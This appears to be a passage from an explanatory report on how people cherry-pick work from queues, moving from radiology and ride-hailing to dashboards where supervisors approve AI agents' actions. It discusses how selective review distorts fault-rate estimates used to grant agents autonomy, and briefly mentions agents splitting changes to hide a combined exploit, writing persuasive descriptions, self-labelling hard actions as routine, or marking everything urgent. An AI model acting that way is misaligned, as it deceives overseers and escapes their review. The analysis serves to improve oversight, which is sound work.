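Another argument for choice is that people know what they are good at. In the *LBA* simulation, a scan takes 3 minutes for a reader who specialises in it and 9 minutes for one who doesn't. If two readers each get a scan from the other's specialty, they spend 18 minutes between them on work that would take 6 if they swapped.

Software can avoid that mistake if it has a list of specialties, and the cancer centre's radiologists were already organised into 20 specialist groups. The software is less likely to have a record that a radiologist discussed this patient with the surgeon yesterday, or hasn't slept.

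There is little evidence that people use what they know about their own skills well when they choose their work. Chan found little sign that physicians got faster by matching patients to their skills, and Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists' own reordering made them slower. A department could instead assign scans and let people swap them. At Texas Children's Hospital, radiologists read 91 percent of the scans assigned to them, and colleagues presumably took the rest. Andrew Sher, who worked on the system, advises other hospitals not to force radiologists to read scans they aren't comfortable with.

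Workers may also value choice for its own sake. *LBA* warns that medical staff might resist even its short lists. None of these studies measures how much pay radiologists would give up to keep that choice, or how many would leave without it. Removing choice could also reduce output. In Kagan's experiment with grocery orders, a strict first-in, first-out rule slowed the most able workers.

### When the first in line can refuse

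A strict order may not remove cherry-picking at all if workers can refuse what the system offers them. Castro and colleagues analyse this problem at airports, where ride-hailing platforms offer each trip to the driver who has waited longest. A driver at the front who declines a short trip keeps that place and gets another offer within seconds, so it makes sense to wait for a long one.

In one example, passengers request one long trip, six trips downtown and three short trips each minute, which pay the driver $75, $25 and $15 respectively. Five drivers arrive each minute, and waiting costs a driver $20 an hour in lost earnings elsewhere. The long trip pays $50 more than a trip downtown, so a driver should be willing to wait up to 150 minutes for it. Since one long trip leaves each minute, the first 150 drivers in the queue refuse to go downtown.

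A driver takes about ten seconds to refuse, and passengers give up after 12 refusals, so a downtown trip never reaches anyone who would accept it. The platform completes one trip a minute when it could complete five. The drivers don't benefit either, because the queue grows until the wait for a long trip costs them the whole $75.

Forcing drivers to accept the first offer would restore all five trips. But a driver who had waited two hours might then get a $9 fare while the next driver got $60, and Castro and colleagues argue that such gaps eventually lead drivers to leave the platform. Offering cheap trips only to drivers further back would also work, since those drivers would accept less money to skip the rest of the queue. But drivers at the front would consider this unfair, because they would no longer be offered trips to some destinations.

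Castro and colleagues propose randomised first-in, first-out instead. The platform divides the queue into groups and offers each trip to a random driver in the front group, then, if that driver refuses, to a random driver in the next group. With groups of 50, for example, a trip would pass the first 150 drivers after three refusals instead of 150. Drivers also have more reason to accept, because the next offer will probably go to someone else in their group. Castro and colleagues prove that, with suitable groups, this method completes as many trips as forced acceptance would, and their simulations with Chicago data show large gains over strict order.

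Radiologists could still cherry-pick if a hospital assigns scans but lets them decline without penalty and immediately offers another. Offering scans at random might help in quiet periods, when several radiologists are waiting for work. It would do little during a backlog, because anyone who refused a scan would get another straight away. The hospital would then need some other limit, such as a fixed number of refusals per shift.

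## Dashboards where people approve the work of AI agents

A person who runs several AI agents has to answer their questions, approve some of their actions and check their finished work. Software companies now offer dashboards that collect these requests in a list, and the person usually decides which to open first.

No study appears to have tested whether people cherry-pick from an approval dashboard. The reasons to expect it are that these dashboards closely resemble hospital queues and that there is indirect evidence from programmers who review AI-written code.

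### Three dashboards

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a screen called agent view that lists a programmer's background sessions. Sessions that are ready for review or need input come first. Each row shows the session's name, its age and a one-line summary written by a small AI model. The programmer can open any session, pin it to the top or move it within its group.

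A session's age counts from when it started, so the agent in an old session may have asked its question a minute ago. The programmer has to open a side panel to see how long the session has been waiting for an answer. A session that needs permission to act waits indefinitely. If an agent has asked a question and nobody opens the session for about an hour, the software stops the process to free up resources and resumes it when somebody replies.

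Jira, a program that teams use to track their work, has a similar personal list. Atlassian's *View and manage agent sessions in Jira* explains that the list groups sessions by whether the agent needs input, is working or has finished. Each entry shows the agent, the task and the time of the last update, and the most recently updated sessions come first. An agent waiting for an answer presumably posts no updates, so its session moves down the list as others update, whereas an ageing rule would move it up the longer it waited.

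UiPath sells software for automating office work, and its agents can refer decisions to people. According to UiPath's *Escalations*, whoever sets up the agent can send these decisions to one person, to each member of a group in turn, or to the member with the fewest pending tasks. They can also offer a decision to the whole group for anyone to claim. UiPath's *Managing actions* adds that users with the right permissions can assign themselves an unclaimed item and later put it back.

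People can sort the UiPath inbox by priority, title or type, or by time with the newest first, according to UiPath's *Exploring actions*. Unclaimed items can wait a long time, because they have no default time limit and stay where they are, according to a user's reply in the forum thread *UiPath Action Center Unassigned*. The team can set a timer from 15 minutes to 90 days, after which the software sends a notification or reassigns the task, as described in UiPath's *Configuring task timer*.

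### How closely they resemble hospital queues

All three products let people choose what to do next, at least from their own list. In Claude Code and Jira, the list belongs to one person, as it did for the radiologists Ibanez and colleagues studied, so a supervisor who skips a hard item will usually have to come back to it. With UiPath's group option, a colleague may take the skipped item instead, much as another doctor may take a skipped patient from an emergency department's waiting room.

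A supervisor can only partly judge how difficult an item is from its summary or task type, much as a physician can only partly judge a visit from the phrase giving its reason. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that somebody must accept or reject, offer better clues. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the size of a change and the kinds of file it touches predict how much review it will need. Reviewers can usually see both before they start reading.

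Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who could compare, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Most had used AI to help them review, but those who had were slightly more likely to struggle to keep up, perhaps because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI.

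The least certain condition is that reviewers get credit for each item they complete. UiPath's overview page shows how many items are complete, the average time to complete one and how each user handles their items. A manager who ranked people by those figures would reward them for choosing short items, but the product doesn't require managers to do this. One developer told Newman and colleagues about needing to merge three pull requests a week. That target rewards people for getting their own code accepted, so it gives them more reason to put off reviewing altogether than to review easy changes first.

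### What reviewers of AI-written code say they do

Many of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed choose what to review. About 41 percent first assess a pull request to decide whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it. Forty percent sort the queue by importance or by where they can add most, and 30 percent have narrowed the range of changes they review.

Reviewers who choose which changes to review first are not necessarily cherry-picking. One interviewee waits to review a change that has build errors, because its author will have to alter it anyway. Another starts with changes from a colleague who works on critical parts of the product. A manager would probably accept both reasons.

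Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked more directly about what reviewers leave until later. They surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and offered them a list of reasons for deferring or skipping an AI-written pull request:

| Reason for deferring or skipping | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large change, not clearly divided up | 51.0% |
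| Changed behaviour but no tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code with no context or rationale | 46.4% |
| Failed automatic checks, with no attempt at a fix | 39.7% |

Only 8.4 percent said they try to review everything fairly regardless of such factors. Only 13.4 percent said they review AI-written changes last, so the reviewers seem to object to particular changes more than to AI authorship.

Each reason in the table makes a change harder to review, but most are also faults that the author could fix. Sending back an enormous change and asking for smaller ones may save everybody time, while just leaving it in the list is more like a radiologist avoiding a stopper case. The survey counts both as deferring or skipping. It also relies on what people say they do, and in Kagan's grocery experiment people overstated how often they picked easy work.

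### What the records show

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several studies of what happened to pull requests from coding agents. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, meaning accepted into the program, whichever agent wrote them. Researchers examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed.

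This is consistent with reviewers avoiding large changes, but large changes may also contain more mistakes or be less welcome. Merge rates don't show which change a reviewer opened first or what else was waiting at the time.

Some evidence points against cherry-picking. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* cites earlier research that found only weak correlations between a pull request's size and its time to merge. The correlations should be stronger if reviewers consistently took small pull requests first. However, time to merge excludes pull requests that were never merged, which may include large ones that reviewers kept passing over.

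Waiting times vary widely. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7 percent of the merged agent pull requests in one curated set were merged within six minutes, while merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster, found that 26 percent of rejections took more than a week, compared with 6 percent of merges.

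Fast merges and slow rejections don't necessarily mean that easy changes go through quickly while hard ones go stale. A six-minute merge may be automatic, or the person merging may have watched the agent write the code. Some of the slow rejections weren't reviewers' decisions, because pull requests from Devin, another coding agent, close automatically after a period of inactivity.

Bloomberg's agent Pomona makes deliberately small changes. *Pomona* (2026) reports that the first team to use it merged or rejected all 39 of its pull requests in three months, usually after a brief review. A team member started each pull request by hand to control how many arrived. The team may have kept up because the changes were small, or because there were only about three a week.

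### A prediction, and how to test it

This evidence supports a prediction at most. Supervisors will probably take quick items ahead of hard ones more often as their lists grow, especially where several people share a pool and a manager counts completed items. On personal lists, hard items will probably be delayed more often than left to colleagues. The hospital studies found modest shifts in what people chose, so supervisors are unlikely to handle only easy items.

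The makers of a dashboard could use their own logs to test the prediction that supervisors open the quickest items first. Each time a supervisor opened an item, the software would record everything else that was waiting, how long each item had waited and how long each would probably take to review. The makers could also show the expected review time to only a random half of the supervisors, to find out whether seeing it changes which items they open. If expected review time didn't affect the order in which supervisors opened items, the prediction would be wrong.

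The logs would also need to record how carefully people reviewed, because a supervisor can avoid a hard item without skipping it. Unlike a radiologist, who has to write a report, a supervisor can press "approve" without reading anything. About 35 percent of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said that at least half the time they hadn't reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted, and one interviewee said that lots of people "just rubber stamp" changes. A study that measured only which items people picked would find no cherry-picking by someone who approved every item in order after a two-second glance.

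### When agents are blocked

Delaying a radiologist's scan usually delays one patient, but an agent waiting for an answer may be holding up other agents. Two rows that look alike on the dashboard can therefore differ enormously in how much work a delay holds up.

Suppose one decision will take 20 minutes and is holding up ten agents, while another will take 4 minutes and is holding up one. If the supervisor makes the quick decision first, one agent waits 4 minutes and ten wait 24, for a total of 244 agent-minutes. If the long decision goes first, ten agents wait 20 minutes and one waits 24, for a total of 224. The c-mu rule, which here divides the number of agents waiting by the minutes the decision takes, also puts the long decision first, since 10/20 is more than 1/4. If only five agents were waiting on the long decision, the two orders would be equally good, and with fewer, the quick decision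 should go first.

A supervisor would struggle to apply this rule from the screens described above. Claude Code's agent view doesn't give separate rows to the helper agents that a session starts, so one row may represent a single agent or a whole team. Jira's rows show the task and the time of the last update, but not how much other work depends on the answer.

The number of agents waiting for review is only a rough guide to how much harm a delay does. Holding up ten agents that are tidying documentation may matter less than holding up one that is repairing a broken payment system. An idle agent uses few resources, especially if the software stops its process, and it may have other work to do. The harm depends mainly on what people need the results for. Finished work that nobody needs until Friday can wait, however many agents produced it.

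### Agents affect how hard their work looks

An agent can often split its work into smaller pieces, which can't be done with patients. Ten changes that each take two minutes to review are less daunting than one that takes twenty, and the supervisor can deal with an urgent question between them. Some teams already require small changes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18 percent of developers had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity.

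Splitting work into separate changes can hide a problem that appears only when they are combined. One change might let users upload files, and another might let the program run any file in a certain folder. Each looks reasonable, but together they let a stranger run code on the company's server. Reviewers who pick small items one by one, or divide them among colleagues, could approve both. One team that Newman and colleagues interviewed already had several open pull requests that depended on each other, which made it very hard to know what merging any of them would do.

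Agents also write much of the text that people use to judge their work. A model writes the summary in Claude Code's list, and coding agents write the descriptions of their pull requests. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found systematic differences in how agents wrote these descriptions. These differences were associated with how much people engaged with a change and whether they merged it.

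This could distort picking in either direction, because a vague description makes a simple change look troublesome and a confident, tidy one can make a risky change look simple. If a company favoured agents whose work got approved quickly, it could unintentionally end up with agents that are good at making their work sound easy to approve. A dashboard can reduce this risk by estimating difficulty from the files an agent changed. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, features drawn from the changed files predicted review effort far better than the description did.

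### When nobody answers in time

A hard scan that everyone avoids is still unread the next day. An approval request that everyone avoids may be decided by a timer.

Zapier, which connects apps into automated workflows, lets the person who builds a workflow pause it until somebody reviews a step. The builder also chooses whether the workflow continues or ends if the reviewer doesn't respond in time. Elastic, whose software includes security tools, gives reviewers 24 hours by default, after which the approval step fails.

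Neither default is always safe. If the workflow continues, the requests that people found hardest to judge go ahead without anyone's approval. Ending it can also do harm. In one of Elastic's examples, a workflow asks for permission to disconnect a computer that has triggered a security alert. If the analyst keeps choosing simpler requests until the timer runs out, a computer that may be under attack stays connected.

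Cherry-picking in these systems can therefore delay hard items or even settle them without anyone making a decision, and the record may not make this clear. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a filter that lets a company's administrators list agent sessions that are waiting for a user or have timed out.

### What chosen reviews hide

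Companies are likely to use review results to decide how much an agent may do alone. If supervisors choose what they review, those results can be badly misleading even when every review is correct.

Suppose agents propose 100 actions. Of these, 80 are routine and 1 percent of them are faulty, while 20 are hard and 15 percent of them are faulty. A busy supervisor reviews 70 routine actions and 2 hard ones, and spots every fault in them. On average, the results are:

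| | Routine | Hard | Faulty actions | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 70 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| Not reviewed | 10 | 18 | 2.8 | 10% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.8% |

The supervisor sees a fault rate of 1.4 percent, a little over a third of the true rate. The actions nobody reviewed are about seven times as likely to be faulty as the ones the supervisor saw. If a timer lets those 28 unreviewed actions go ahead, 2.8 faulty ones go through. If it cancels them, the company loses about 25 sound actions.

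Suppose the company lets agents act without approval once fewer than 2 percent of their reviewed actions are faulty. These agents would pass, although their true fault rate is nearly twice the limit. Reviewing more actions chosen in the same way wouldn't help. After 7,200 reviews, the measured rate would still be about 1.4 percent, and the company would be more confident in it.

Reviewers would also be slow to notice that an agent had got worse. If an update doubled the fault rate on hard actions from 15 to 30 percent, the fault rate across all actions would rise from 3.8 to 6.8 percent. The rate among reviewed actions would rise only from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and the agents would still pass.

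The company could try to correct the figures by calculating a separate rate for each kind of action and weighting each by how common that kind is. That works on average if the supervisor picks at random within each kind. But there is a 72 percent chance that neither of the two hard actions reviewed is faulty, in which case the weighted estimate will be too low. A supervisor who dislikes hard items will probably also have picked the two easiest of the hard actions, so combining many weeks of reviews may not fix the problem.

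The company would do less harm if it let agents act alone only on routine actions. The supervisor's 70 reviews would be good evidence for that decision, and the supervisor could spend the time saved on hard actions. The danger is treating a record of routine work as evidence about everything the agent does. It also matters who labels actions as routine, because an agent that labels its own could get a hard one through without review.

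UiPath's software can store how people resolved an escalation and automatically reuse the answer when a comparable case comes up. If people mostly resolve simple cases, most of the stored answers will be about simple cases, and the results will depend on how well the software detects that a new case is different.

Picking can also make faults look more common than they are. A supervisor who reviews all 20 hard actions and 52 routine ones will find that 4.9 percent are faulty, which is higher than the true rate. This supervisor may still be doing the job well, since those 72 reviews catch 3.5 of the 3.8 faults on average. Catching the most faults and measuring how common they are often require different reviews, so a company that wants both may need to do some reviews for each purpose.

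### Showing one item at a time

The most direct way to stop supervisors from choosing which items to review is to show them only the next one. They also don't have to search the list, and they can't leave hard items at the bottom.

Supervisors who can't choose their next item lose the chance to use what they know. One who has just spent 15 minutes understanding a database may want to take the next question about the same database, and 21 percent of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said they do related reviews together to reduce switching. The hospital evidence suggests letting people decline an item a limited number of times.

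A supervisor who can't skip a hard item can still approve it unread, a risk that hospitals face less. With free choice, the supervisor might have left that item until the afternoon and then reviewed it properly. A company that removes choice should therefore watch for hard items that people approve unusually quickly. UiPath's option of sending each item to the person with the fewest pending tasks could also encourage the stalling that Chan found in an emergency department.

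### Ordering by delay cost and risk

A dashboard could keep the list visible but put the most valuable decision at the top. In radiology, *When AI Is Not Enough* (Cai and Zychlinski) derives such a rule for scans that AI has labelled as suspicious or clear. The rule weighs the harm from waiting, the chance that the AI is wrong, the benefit of correcting it, and the time a radiologist will need. Cai and Zychlinski assume that a mislabelled scan takes longer to review because the AI's label influences the radiologist. This assumption can change which group of scans should go first.

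The rule also counts the loss when a patient gives up waiting and leaves. The equivalent on an approval dashboard is a request that times out, and the loss depends on what happens to the request when it does.

Reviewing the riskiest actions first can find fewer faults if they take much longer to review. Suppose routine actions in the example take 2 minutes to review and hard ones take 20. The supervisor's 72 reviews then took three hours and found one fault on average. In the same time, the supervisor could review nine hard actions and find 1.35 faults on average. If hard actions took more than 15 times as long as routine ones, reviewing routine actions would find more faults per hour, although a fault in a hard action may do far more damage.

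This design depends on estimates that teams or agents can inflate. If priority rises with the number of blocked agents, a team can move its work up the list by splitting one job among ten agents. If agents report their own urgency, they may mark everything as urgent. Low-ranked items also need a maximum wait.

### Assigning a random share

The simplest protection against biased figures is to have software pick some items at random and require a full review of each. Supervisors could choose the rest of their work, but they couldn't swap a randomly picked item for an easier one. The company would estimate the fault rate from the random reviews alone. These reviews would also keep supervisors in practice with hard cases.

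In the example, a random 10 percent would contain 8 routine actions and 2 hard ones on average. Reviewing them would take 56 minutes, nearly a third of the supervisor's three hours, leaving about two hours for the other reviews.

The results would also come slowly. After 300 random reviews, or 30 batches of 100 actions, the estimate would usually fall between 1.6 and 6 percent, which is just enough to show that 1.4 percent was too low. Sampling more of the hard actions would give the same precision with fewer reviews, but splitting the sample evenly between hard and easy actions would take more time overall, because each hard review takes ten times as long. If the agents change every month, the company may never collect enough reviews of one version, and would have to give the agents freedom more cautiously or review a larger sample.

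### Credit by expected effort

If managers count reviews at all, they could give a 20-minute review ten times the credit of a 2-minute one. This would remove the advantage reviewers gain by leaving hard items to colleagues. For code, predictions of review effort are good enough to be useful. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, the 20 percent of changes with the highest predicted effort accounted for 69 percent of the total review effort.

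That study, however, measured effort by the number of reviews and comments, not by time. A change that a reviewer studies silently for an hour and then approves would count as very little work. A company would have to collect its own timings, and would have the same problems with interruptions and unusual cases that radiology departments have. Credit based on the size of a change would also encourage reviewers to choose bloated changes over concise ones.

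A larger problem is that a supervisor could approve a hard item in 20 seconds and still get 20 minutes of credit for it. Crediting the time spent instead would remove that temptation but reward people for leaving the window open. The company could ask a second person to repeat a random sample of the reviews that earned the most credit, but each repeat would take 20 minutes from someone who already has a queue.
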